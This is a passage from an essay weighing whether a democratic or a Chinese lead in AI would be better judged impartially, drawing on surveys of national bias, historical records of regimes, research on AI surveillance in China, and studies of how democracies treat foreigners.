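An alliance could also lead people to excuse abuses that they would condemn elsewhere. Xu, Chewning and Wang (2025), in *We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are*, tested this on two national samples, of 1,000 and 4,002 American adults. They varied two facts about the country building a bomb: whether it was an American ally, and whether it imprisoned or tortured citizens for their beliefs. The larger survey gave these results:

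| Support for a strike | Violates human rights | Respects human rights |
|---|---|---|
| Not an American ally | 46.9% | 38.3% |
| American ally | 46.4% | 33.8% |

Respondents were almost exactly as willing to attack an ally that tortured people as a non-ally that did the same, so they showed no double standard in the ally's favour. If anything, an alliance made them less willing to attack a country only while it behaved well, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The smaller survey also found no double standard.

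This result is evidence against the idea that people forgive anything their own side does. But the experiment included only democracies and didn't ask respondents about their own country. Americans may judge allies and non-allies by the same standard and still be lenient with their own government. The choice of policy may also matter. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less willing to punish strategic partners with sanctions or aid cuts, but also a study of aid that found no such leniency.

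### Who favours their own side

Some experiments find that bad faith in judging one's own country occurs mainly in one kind of patriot, whereas Keller suspected patriots in general of it. *Collective narcissism can warp your moral judgments, according to new psychology research* (Dolan, 2021) describes four studies by Konrad Bocian, Aleksandra Cichocka and Bogdan Wojciszke. Collective narcissists have an exaggerated belief in their own group's greatness and think others fail to appreciate it.

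In two of the studies, 589 people in Poland and Britain read about a pub owner who threw out foreign customers after someone else had started a quarrel, and about a prosecutor who dropped the case. British participants high in collective narcissism thought the prosecutor more moral if he was British than if he was Polish. People who simply identified strongly with their nation did not show this effect.

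Another of the studies comes close to testing the own-bloc standard against the impartial one. In it, 711 Americans judged Donald Trump's decision to stand by Saudi Arabia despite information that its crown prince had known of the plan to murder the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Some participants read that Trump had acted to help the American economy, and others that he had acted to help the world economy. By the impartial standard, a benefit to the world should excuse the decision at least as well as a benefit to one country. But participants high in collective narcissism found the decision less immoral when it served the United States. Among those low in collective narcissism, judgements did not differ significantly between the two versions.

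Most people also accept an impartial principle about harm, at least when asked about it in general terms. Bai, Gauri and Fiske (2021), in *Cosmopolitan morality trades off in-group for the world, separating benefits and protection*, surveyed 5,772 people in eight countries, including the United States and China. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a six-point scale. One statement said that it is as bad when their own military accidentally kills foreign civilians as when a foreign military accidentally kills civilians from their own country. On protection from harm, 95 per cent leaned towards treating everyone equally, but only 46 per cent did on sharing benefits. A typical statement about benefits said that citizens should accept a lower standard of living if this increased global equality. Americans were the least willing of the eight nationalities to share benefits.

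The division matches McMahan's distinction between handing out benefits and causing harm. It also suggests that more people would support an appeal to impartiality about AI if it were about the danger that racing adds for foreigners than if it were about Americans sharing the profits. But someone may sincerely believe that foreign deaths count equally and still underestimate how many deaths her own government's policy risks.

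Such attitudes can change somewhat. In another experiment with 1,162 Americans, Bai and colleagues had some participants read cosmopolitan statements before choosing between a donation to their country and one to the world. Those participants were more likely to choose the world, although the change may have been temporary.

Taking up a neutral position, as Adam Smith recommended, doesn't make people agree. In *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, Petrova (2026) reports on six studies by Julia Elad-Strenger, Daniel Statman and Thomas Kessler, with thousands of participants in Israel and the United States. In most of them, participants read about a country that had been attacked and planned to strike an enemy headquarters in a populated area. They then gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable.

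The researchers used scenarios with real rivals, real partners and invented countries. In the scenarios with invented countries, participants either imagined being citizens of the country carrying out the strike or were neutral observers. People on the right accepted more deaths than people on the left in every version. The best explanation was that people on the left cared more about harm and fairness to individuals, while differences in group loyalty explained less.

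In the same way, two people who are equally loyal to America could disagree about racing because one of them tolerates more danger to bystanders. They would still disagree if neither had any national attachment. But the studies compared left with right, so they don't rule out that a neutral position made both sides more careful.

Bias towards one's own side is common but not universal, and a biased person can still reach a true conclusion. Oskamp's students may have judged Soviet actions harshly out of loyalty, but the Soviet Union did hold Eastern Europe by force. Opinion experiments can't show whether democracies treat people better, which has to be judged from their record.

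### Experiments and surveys on the AI race

Researchers have done less work of this kind on AI. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked some Americans to rate American AI research and others to rate Chinese research. American research was rated "above average" or "best in the world" by 46 per cent of those asked about it, and Chinese research by 52 per cent. The United States and China were in fact the world's two leaders, so respondents underrated both and did not favour their own country.

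People can therefore be loyal to their own country and still think highly of a rival's abilities. Exaggerating those abilities may even make a race look more urgent, so anyone checking the case for racing for bias should also look for inflated fears.

Zhang and Dafoe also tested the effect of different arguments. All respondents read that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some also read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a National Security Council official. Others read that a race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third group read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

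The version with Musk's warning reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. The other versions, including the nationalist argument and the appeal to common humanity, had little effect. These results don't show that people ignore humanity's interests, because the two warnings differed in both speaker and wording. Many respondents also saw no conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China. Across the whole sample, agreement with one policy was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (a correlation of −0.05).

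More recent surveys record opinions without testing what causes them. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) covers 2,000 Americans. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. People who knew more about AI valued American leadership more but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from a broader view of China as a competitor and has little to do with AI itself. If so, it could still be a reasonable fear of the Communist Party, or a rivalry that would continue under a different regime.

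People can value a lead and still reject some of the risks of keeping it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), which reports an April survey, found that most American voters would choose stricter rules for AI even if China might then take the lead. The questions in both polls named only America and China, so the answers can't show whether respondents had the United States in mind or democracies in general.

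### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have varied nationality and regime type separately while asking who should control the most capable AI. The simplest design would describe four futures, in which the controlling government is a democratic United States, an authoritarian United States, a democratic China or an authoritarian China. Each respondent would read about one of them and rate it from 0 to 100. Suppose that Americans gave these average ratings, which are invented:

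| Country in control | As a democracy | As an authoritarian state |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 60 |
| China | 50 | 20 |

People in today's debate compare only a democratic United States with an authoritarian China, whose ratings differ by 60 points. On these numbers, democracy adds an average of 25 points (20 for the United States and 30 for China), and being American adds an average of 35 (30 if both countries are democracies and 40 if neither is). Nationality would then account for more than half of the preference, which advocates attribute to regime type. Americans would also rather have an American dictatorship in control than a Chinese democracy. If the ratings for those two were swapped, regime type would account for more than half.

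Respondents would have to find all four futures believable, so the researchers could adapt the story of the wounded president and let luck decide the regime. An American president who has suspended elections could die of a heart attack, after which elections resume, or recover and stay in power. A Chinese leader who is about to hold free elections could survive a heart attack and hold them, or die and be replaced by someone who cancels them. The researchers could then ask about each country's earlier alliances and its treatment of foreigners to check whether respondents had still assumed different things about it.

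A single rating wouldn't show whether respondents were judging impartially or out of national loyalty. They should also rate how good each future would be for their own country, for the people of the controlling country and for everyone else, and say how much extra risk of catastrophe they would accept to prevent it. An American who rated a lead by a democratic China as bad for America but good for the world would be openly partial. If she rated it as bad for everyone, she would have to explain why China's being a democracy no longer counted in its favour.

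Asking Kenyans the same questions would test whether people from neither country care about regime type. Ordinary opinion polls abroad cannot isolate that effect. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and human control. A study of that size could instead vary which country controls the AI and what kind of regime it has. Ideally it would include officials and AI company staff, who have more say over racing than students or the public.

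Researchers probably couldn't ask people in China about the Communist Party losing power, and respondents might not answer candidly if asked. They could instead ask about an unnamed country, as Bell and Quek did, and vary whether it was a democracy and whether it was China's ally. That version would measure loyalty to a bloc but miss any special attachment Chinese respondents have to China itself.

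## What the record shows for people living under each kind of government

An impartial judge gives repression the same weight no matter who suffers it. The case for democracies to lead in AI therefore depends partly on how each kind of government treats its own citizens and partly on whether a democratic lead would change that treatment.

### Famine, income and mass killing

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy had ever had a famine. He argued that famines usually happen because some group, such as farm labourers, loses the income to buy food, and seldom because of a simple lack of food. A government can prevent mass death fairly cheaply by hiring these people for public works. Rulers who face elections and a free press have a strong motive to do this, and newspapers warn them early. Bengal's famine of 1943, under British rule, killed around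 three million people, and India has had nothing on that scale since independence. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed about 30 million by the estimate Sen used. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, no newspaper could contradict them, and the government kept its disastrous farm policies for three years.

Sen claimed that famines don't happen in functioning democracies. Critics cite Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. His defenders can reply that those democracies weren't functioning, which makes the claim hard to refute. Sen also saw a limit to what democracy had done for India, because voters and journalists respond much more to a sudden disaster than to chronic hunger. In 1989, he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it led to more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's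 famine had.

Democracies are also richer on average, but that alone doesn't show that democracy made them rich. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) notes that research on whether democracy causes growth had found weak effects at best. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, found a larger effect: moving to democracy raised income per person by about 20 per cent in the long run. According to MIT News, they examined 184 countries from 1960 to 2010, including 122 moves to democracy. Simply comparing incomes before and after would mislead, because countries often democratise during a slump and might have recovered anyway. They therefore adjusted for each country's permanent features and its earlier income trend, and two other statistical methods gave similar results.

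A gain of 20 per cent over 25 years is about 0.7 per cent a year, which other causes can easily outweigh. China has grown far faster than that under one-party rule, and its people now live about as long as Americans do. The average effect of 122 transitions is a weak guide to how democracy would affect Chinese incomes.

The difference between regimes is much larger for mass killing. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million people outside combat between 1900 and 1987. He attributed about 138 million of those deaths to totalitarian states and 2 million to democracies, whose victims were mostly foreigners. Many historians think some of his figures are far too high, especially the 62 million for the Soviet Union, but even cutting the totalitarian total by three-quarters would leave it about 17 times the total for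 democracies.

A few regimes account for most of Rummel's total, so the total doesn't show how an ordinary autocracy behaves. Barbara Harff made a fairer comparison in 2003 by looking only at countries already in crisis. Of 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. With other factors held constant, such killing was about three and a half times as likely in autocracies as in democracies.

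Elections alone aren't enough to protect people from government abuse. Christian Davenport and David Armstrong studied 147 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found that more democracy meant less political imprisonment, torture and killing only once a country had passed a fairly high threshold of democracy, and made no difference below it. A country leading in AI that kept its elections but lost its independent courts could therefore lose much of what makes a democracy's lead desirable.

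### Xinjiang and the need for enforcers

The best-documented use of AI for repression is in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a mobile app that the police there used. The app sent data to a central system, which combined identity checks, location records and reports from officials, and flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. A leaked police bulletin records that in one week of June 2017 the system produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and arrested another 706. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity.

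The software picked out suspects, but people still had to arrest and guard them. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs in one year, and the government also sent officials to stay in Uyghur homes. So far, AI has allowed each enforcer to control more people but has not made enforcers unnecessary.

A ruler who depends on enforcers can lose power when they refuse to obey. In Leipzig in October 1989, some 70,000 East Germans marched against their government and the security forces held back. Two years later, Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Surveillance also takes many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees for 16 million inhabitants, or roughly one for every 180, not counting its large network of informers. At that ratio,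 China would need nearly 8 million employees.

AI could take over this work in stages. Cameras and language models can already watch streets and read messages, and software can pick out suspects. Drones and robots might eventually make arrests and break up crowds. At each stage the ruler needs fewer people who might take a bribe, warn a neighbour or disobey. If machines could do all of it, a crowd like Leipzig's would have nobody to win over, and a government could survive without even the support of its police.

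Oscar Delaney suggests in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* that a dominant CCP might become milder, since rulers who can't lose power have less to fear from a protest or a critical article. But Delaney concedes that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed once they felt secure, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything.

With the same technology, an American president would no longer need willing soldiers. In the LessWrong thread that Tomás B. started, the commenter sanyer argued that any group controlling a superintelligence would gain so much power over its fellow citizens that checks and balances would fail. Courts and elections make that harder in the United States than in China, where the Party already controls the courts and the army. But American courts and elections were designed for a state that has to persuade people to carry out its orders.

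### What facial recognition did for the Chinese police

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues measured how AI affects political control in China. They combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. When unrest in a prefecture (an area smaller than a province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. The effect was somewhat larger when the economists looked only at unrest they could trace to the weather, which affects whether people protest but shouldn't by itself lead the police to buy software.

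They then tested whether the technology worked by comparing prefectures during weather that tends to bring unrest. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, that weather produced about a quarter less unrest. Unrest fell by about half where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone had no effect. AI bought by other government departments made no significant difference, which suggests that the results don't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

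Police forces that had bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is direct evidence that AI can replace some, but not all, human enforcers.

The estimate of a quarter is uncertain. It just misses the usual standard of statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis but meets it in others. The prefectures that bought the most AI may also have differed from the others in ways the economists couldn't measure. Beraja and colleagues also say AI isn't yet the main source of China's political stability, but the contracts they studied date from 2013 to 2019, when the software was far less capable than now.

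### Whether an American lead would reduce repression in China

The United States led in AI throughout those years, but the Chinese police still bought what they needed. That is a problem for the case for a democratic lead. A lead would help people in China only if the United States used it to deny their government something it needs for repression.

Computing power is the obvious candidate. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. A shortage on that scale slows the training of the most capable models, but repression may need much less. Suppose that a government wanted a small language model, with 10 billion parameters, to read everything its people wrote. If 1.4 billion people each produced 10,000 tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one), and if reading a token took two calculations per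 parameter, the daily total would be:

1.4 billion × 10,000 × 20 billion = 2.8 × 10²³ calculations

An Nvidia H200 running at 30 per cent of its top speed does about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day, so the job would take about 11,000 of these chips. China already has many times that much computing power. Analysing video from every street camera, or having a capable AI agent follow each suspect, would take far more, so chip limits might hold the police back in those cases. But a government that cares most about staying in power would probably give scarce chips to its police before businesses.

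A delay can still be valuable if the regime might change while it lasts. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the Communist Party loses power or loosens its control, but only for as long as it depends on human enforcers. Delaying full automation by two years would then add about 2 percentage points to the chance that people in China escape permanent dictatorship. In expectation, that is equivalent to freeing 28 million of China's 1.4 billion people for certain. The benefit is still smaller than the harm in the worked example above, where racing added 7 percentage points to everyone's chance of catastrophe. Chip limits could bring about the delay without making American labs race.

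Washington also acted more directly against repression in October 2019, when it restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese companies for their part in the repression in Xinjiang. Another result in *AI-tocracy* supports targeting these companies. A company that won its first police contract after local unrest released about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 49 per cent, many of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. The contracts brought in money and gave companies access to government data such as street video, which helped them improve their products. Repression therefore helps to build China's AI industry, and American progress at the frontier does little to interrupt that.

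### Chinese surveillance technology abroad

People in other countries could suffer too if China's technology helped their governments repress them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology, and warned that China's model was spreading with it. But this count doesn't show what those governments did with the technology or whether they could have bought it elsewhere.

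In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 surveillance AI deals made between 2008 and 2021 from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215. To see whether China favoured repressive customers, they compared its sales of surveillance AI with its sales of other advanced technology, such as robots. Being an autocracy or a weak democracy raised a country's chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI by 22 percentage points relative to those other goods. For American surveillance AI, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

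American companies did sell to autocracies, but not unusually often. They announced a deal with Kuwait, for example. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had banned some sales of this kind, but the pattern was similar before the first ban in 2018.

Autocracies and weak democracies also seem to buy Chinese surveillance AI when they feel threatened. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest made a purchase from China 7 to 10 percentage points more likely in the same year. Purchases didn't rise in the years before the unrest, as they might have if a longer trend were driving both. Imports of American surveillance AI didn't rise with unrest, and established democracies didn't buy more from China when they had protests.

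It is less clear that the imports made repression worse. In autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese systems during unrest, elections later became less free and fair. But elections declined by about the same amount in those that bought American systems, though that estimate is less certain. The economists therefore suggest that governments already increasing their control both buy surveillance AI and undermine elections. They also report that only 1 of 21 countries with many such purchases from China later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 with few. Chance could easily produce that difference in so small a group.

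An American lead would help here only if it stopped these governments from getting the technology. Among the world's 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy had 8.5 deals for surveillance AI, of which 2.2 were with China and 0.8 with the United States. About two-thirds of the deals came from elsewhere, including American allies. Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems, which use AI to monitor urban areas. If the United States persuaded its allies to refuse such sales, people under repressive governments might benefit, but only if Chinese companies didn't take over the contracts. If it merely helped American companies win customers from Chinese ones, those customers might still get equally good systems.

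China's critics fear that it will write authoritarian rules into the technical standards that everyone uses, and some advocates want the United States to write democratic ones first. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) examines the proposal that did most to raise this fear, a new basic protocol for the internet called New IP, which the Chinese company Huawei submitted to a United Nations agency in 2019. Newspapers reported that it would let governments track users and cut off their communications. Several governments objected, and the proposal failed.

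Mueller and Yoo doubt that New IP was a plot to export repression. China already controls its internet through licences, state-run international connections, real-name registration and rules that hold companies responsible for what their users post, so it didn't need a new protocol. They find it equally plausible that Huawei and the government wanted to strengthen Chinese industry. They add that the agency works by consensus and that countries adopt its standards voluntarily.

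The argument about internet protocols doesn't contradict the evidence on surveillance sales, because many governments have to adopt a standard, while a police force can buy cameras from a single company. By the same reasoning, if China can't force a protocol on unwilling democracies, the United States probably can't use better AI to force privacy rules on unwilling dictators. American norms might matter most in weak democracies, where judges and journalists could use them against a government that hasn't yet silenced them.

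### Which country would take more care

A democratic lead could be better for everyone, including people in China, if American developers were less likely to lose control of AI. In a comment on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Erich Grunewald argued that a Chinese project would probably be less transparent, so the world would be less likely to hear about near misses and reckless decisions. Grunewald cited the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. American voters, courts, journalists and non-profit groups can also push a company or a government to behave responsibly.

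This resembles Sen's explanation of why democracies avoid famine, and it has the same weakness. A free press helps most with dangers people can see, but AI could go wrong too quickly or quietly for reporters to notice. Another commenter thought labs in both countries were equally opaque, because none of the top ones publish much. But employees who take a safety problem to a newspaper risk their careers in the United States, and in China they may also risk prison.

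Jackson Wagner made a more practical comparison in the same thread, arguing that we should ask whether a country's labs are likely to produce an obedient superintelligence before asking what its leaders would do with one. Wagner asked where to find China's counterparts to the American and British safety institutes, independent testers such as METR, the labs' detailed safety plans and the employees who had resigned over safety.

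AI safety was getting more attention in China than Wagner supposed. In reply, Mitchell Porter cited a 2024 report in which Concordia AI, a Beijing group, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most capable models. The Turing Award winner Andrew Yao had publicly warned of extreme risks from AI. In July 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing such risks.

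The evidence from 2026 still favours American labs on testing. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, reports that as of 2025 none of the thirteen top Chinese labs had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused such requests far less often than leading American models did. But these results concern misuse by customers, and are weak evidence about whether a developer could keep control of a much more capable system. American promises have also weakened since Wagner wrote. Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards.

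Delaney, like Amodei, thinks a large lead leaves time for safety, and adds that China is unlikely to have one. The United States is ahead, so if China overtook it, the Chinese lead would probably be narrow and both countries would race recklessly. This argument passes the country-swap test only in part. The preference for a large lead over a narrow one applies whichever country is ahead, but the preference for the United States depends on its current lead. Delaney also concedes that a state-controlled Chinese project might suffer less from competition among its own labs.

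Some people expect the Chinese Communist Party to be more careful with AI than Washington because it is so determined to stay in power. They cite the political scientist Victor Shih, who discussed the Party's preoccupation with control on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. They reason that a party that tolerates no rival would see an AI it couldn't control as a threat and might restrain it sooner. Party officials already sit inside companies and could watch for signs of danger. A commenter on Delaney's essay adds that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, after meeting a member of China's Politburo, thought China was more likely than the United States to act on the risk of an AI takeover.

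The Party's motive is real, but it could also lead to the opposite policy. An obedient AI would be the best tool for staying in power that any government has ever had, and leaders who wanted one badly enough might take risks to get it. Watching for danger also works only if officials pass on bad news. During the famine of 1958 to 1961 they hid it from their superiors, and they might also hide an unsafe model if reporting it could delay a project their superiors wanted. A Chinese engineer could hardly go to the press, so a warning would work only if someone higher up was willing to listen. In the United States the public would be more likely to find out, but Congress might still do nothing.

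### What each government would do with AI it controlled

If developers do keep control, how well people live will depend on how the government shares what AI produces. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a commenter called sammyboiz expected China to divide the wealth more equally, since American productivity gains had gone mostly to the rich for fifty years. Wagner answered that Xi Jinping, China's leader, opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers investing in industry to giving people money to spend. Wagner thought that if AI took most people's jobs, American voters could change the country's policy at the next election. Voting would help them only if the government still depended on their votes.

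Delaney also hopes for long-term moral progress, such as greater concern for animals, and expects more of it from an open society. Wei Dai, replying to the essay, was less confident in the West and might even slightly prefer a Chinese-led future, despite a family history of trouble with the Communist Party. Wei Dai pointed out that people in the West are more likely to believe that some people deserve eternal punishment, and that an AI serving its owners' values could act on that belief.

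David Althaus's team tested this by surveying people in several countries, 1,084 of whom remained after the team removed careless respondents. Between 16 and 19 per cent of the Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme punishment without end, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of the Americans. Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. Althaus's colleague Clare Harris replied that people answering at random would rarely have given the required combination of answers, and that the main result held up when the team put the careless respondents back in. The survey doesn't support Wei Dai's fear that the West is worse, though an online survey on such a strange question can't establish which country has the crueller values.

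Wei Dai's other doubt, which is harder to answer, is whether Western democracy will survive AGI, wherever it is developed first. AI could concentrate power, or let small groups break away and govern themselves with vast computing power and no outside restraint. Democracies built their good record while their governments needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a government that no longer needed them might treat them differently.

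## How democracies and autocracies have treated people outside their borders

A government that no longer needed its citizens might treat them the way governments already treat foreigners. About 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States, so an impartial judge also has to ask how democratic governments have treated foreigners, who can't vote them out, and whether autocracies have treated foreigners worse.

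### Why good government may stop at the border

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, with two colleagues, developed selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders want above all to stay in power. They explain it in Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, such as all adult citizens in a democracy or the royal family in Saudi Arabia. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A prime minister may need millions of voters, while a military ruler may need only a few hundred officers.

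A leader keeps her coalition loyal by giving its members just enough that they wouldn't do better under a rival. She can hand out private goods, such as cash, contracts or permission to take bribes. She can also pay for public goods, such as clean water and honest courts, which benefit the whole country.

The size of a leader's coalition determines whether it is cheaper to win its support with cash or with public services. Suppose a leader can either divide $1 billion among her supporters or spend it on a water system worth $300 to each citizen. If she depends on 1,000 officers, she can give each of them $1 million, and they will prefer the money. If she depends on 10 million voters, she can give each of them only $100, so they will prefer the water system. People who voted against her will also get clean water, because the pipes serve whole towns.

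None of this helps a Kenyan when the leader is American. A water system in Nairobi doesn't benefit a voter in Ohio, so an American president loses few votes by neglecting it. She may gain votes by getting something Americans want from Kenya, such as a military base or a mineral contract, at the lowest possible price. The theory therefore predicts that democracies will treat their citizens well and bargain hard with everyone else.

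It also predicts that they will often prefer to bargain with dictators. Suppose Washington wants a base in a country where each citizen would need $10 in compensation to accept it. An elected president who depends on 10 million voters would have to provide them with $100 million worth of benefits. A dictator who depends on 1,000 officers could satisfy them with $10,000 and keep the rest of whatever Washington paid.

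In *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built this reasoning into a model of aid as a payment for policy. In *A Political Economy of Aid* (2009), they tested a version of the model on aid from the rich countries of the OECD between 1960 and 2001. They report that poor countries whose rulers had small coalitions were the most likely to receive aid. Among recipients, those with larger coalitions got more, as expected if their cooperation costs more to buy. They conclude that aid helps the leaders on both sides and does the donor's citizens no harm, but leaves the recipient's citizens worse off. They also conclude that donors had little humanitarian motive.

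An autocrat has no more reason to care about foreigners than an elected leader has, and may have more reason to plunder them. Captured land, mines and factories can richly reward a small group of supporters, but would add little to the income of 10 million voters. So on this theory, foreigners have reason to fear both conquest by an autocracy and rule by a dictator who does what a democracy wants.

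The theory is weakest in what it assumes about voters. If enough Americans care whether Kenyans live or die, an American president can win support by saving Kenyan lives, just as she can by building roads in Ohio.

### War and the killing of civilians

Advocates of a democratic lead can point to the democratic peace, the finding that democracies hardly ever go to war with each other. *Does Democracy Cause Peace?* (Ray, 1998) distinguishes this from the claim that democracies fight fewer wars in general, for which the evidence is much weaker. Rudolph Rummel counted 353 pairs of states that fought each other in wars between 1816 and 1991. No pair consisted of two democracies. One state was a democracy in 155 pairs, and neither was in the other 198.

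Democracies were rare for most of that period, and after 1945 most of them were allied against the Soviet Union, so regime type may not fully explain the pattern. Some cases are also borderline, such as the 1999 fighting in Kargil between India and Pakistan, which both had elected governments. Still, most researchers accept the pattern. But it doesn't protect people who live under dictators, since there were 155 wars between a democracy and a non-democracy.

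Selectorate theory offers one explanation. In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999), Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues argue that democratic leaders put more extra resources into a war than autocrats do, because a lost war hurts all their supporters, who are too many to buy off. Democratic leaders therefore avoid fighting other democracies, which would fight equally hard, but they have no such reason to spare a country they can easily beat.

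The reason democracies stay at peace with each other matters for AI, because a large enough lead would make every other country easy to beat, including other democracies. The peace might survive if it rests on shared values, but if democracies are deterred by the prospect of a hard fight, a Canadian or a Kenyan might lose that protection.

During a war, democracy does little to protect the other side's civilians. *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes, 2007) examined wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 non-combatants. They didn't kill fewer in recent wars either. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied the same period and found that regime type didn't explain how many civilians a state killed intentionally, and that signing the Geneva Conventions made no detectable difference.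 States killed more civilians when wars were long, when they fought guerrillas or wars of attrition, and when they had ambitious aims.

The two results are compatible, since a few enormous campaigns could push democracies over Downes's threshold without changing the general pattern. Killing on that scale also usually requires a large navy or air force, which rich democracies are more likely to have. The numbers are rough. Strachan (2008), in *Victims of War*, notes that Downes's estimate of non-combatant deaths in twentieth-century wars ranges from 43 to 54 million.

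In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), Downes traces the deliberate killing of civilians to two motives: the wish to seize land and get rid of the people on it, and desperation to win a long war and save lives on one's own side. His example of desperation is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War. Historians' estimates of the civilian deaths it caused range from about 400,000 to more than 750,000. An elected government answers to the families of its own soldiers, so it has a strong reason to save those soldiers by letting foreigners die instead.

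A quick victory removes that reason. Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* that the United States could avoid deliberately attacking civilians in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 because it was so much stronger. By the same reasoning, a democracy far ahead in AI might fight with more restraint than one in a close contest with China. But the prospect of an easy victory also makes war more tempting, and a war's consequences can outlast its battles. The group Iraq Body Count has documented more than 180,000 violent civilian deaths since the 2003 invasion. American forces killed only a minority of these civilians, but most of the victims would probably not have died violently without the invasion.

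### Elections and coups in other countries

Most of the pressure that powerful states put on weaker ones falls short of war. Levin (2016), in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, looked for cases in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) took costly steps to help one side in another country's election. He found 117 between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. One or both of them interfered in about one in nine of the 937 competitive national elections held in those years.

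Their methods included secret campaign money, threats to withdraw aid and, in the Philippines in 1953, drugging a candidate before a press conference. About two-thirds of the interventions were hidden from voters until after the vote. The two powers backed rival candidates in only seven elections, although American officials often excused their own interventions by saying the other side was doing the same. In *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* (2017), Levin estimates that an intervention raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about three percentage points, enough to change many results.

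Some foreigners benefited. Levin believes American help, including a public promise to lift sanctions, gave Vojislav Kostunica his first-round victory over Slobodan Milošević in Yugoslavia in 2000. Without it, Milošević might have been able to steal the election. But nearly two-thirds of the interventions targeted countries that were already full democracies by the usual measure, so the two powers were often overriding voters who could choose for themselves.

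O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, counts 64 secret and 6 open American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. The United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the secret operations, including at least six meant to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian regime. About eight secret operations and three open ones promoted democracy in an authoritarian state. O'Rourke concludes that American officials supported whichever kind of government they expected to serve American interests, as selectorate theory would predict.

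Being a democracy or an American ally gave a country little protection. In O'Rourke's statistical analysis, secret operations were most likely to succeed against weak states, democracies and American allies. Overall, 39 per cent of the operations replaced the target government. About half of the governments installed this way later fell to a coup, revolution, war or assassination.

The failures often hurt ordinary people as well. Reviewing the book in *Roundtable 13-3* (2021), Ryan Grauer highlights O'Rourke's finding that the targeted countries were more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing in the following years, especially when the operation failed. Washington may have chosen countries already heading for trouble, so the operations may not have caused all of this violence.

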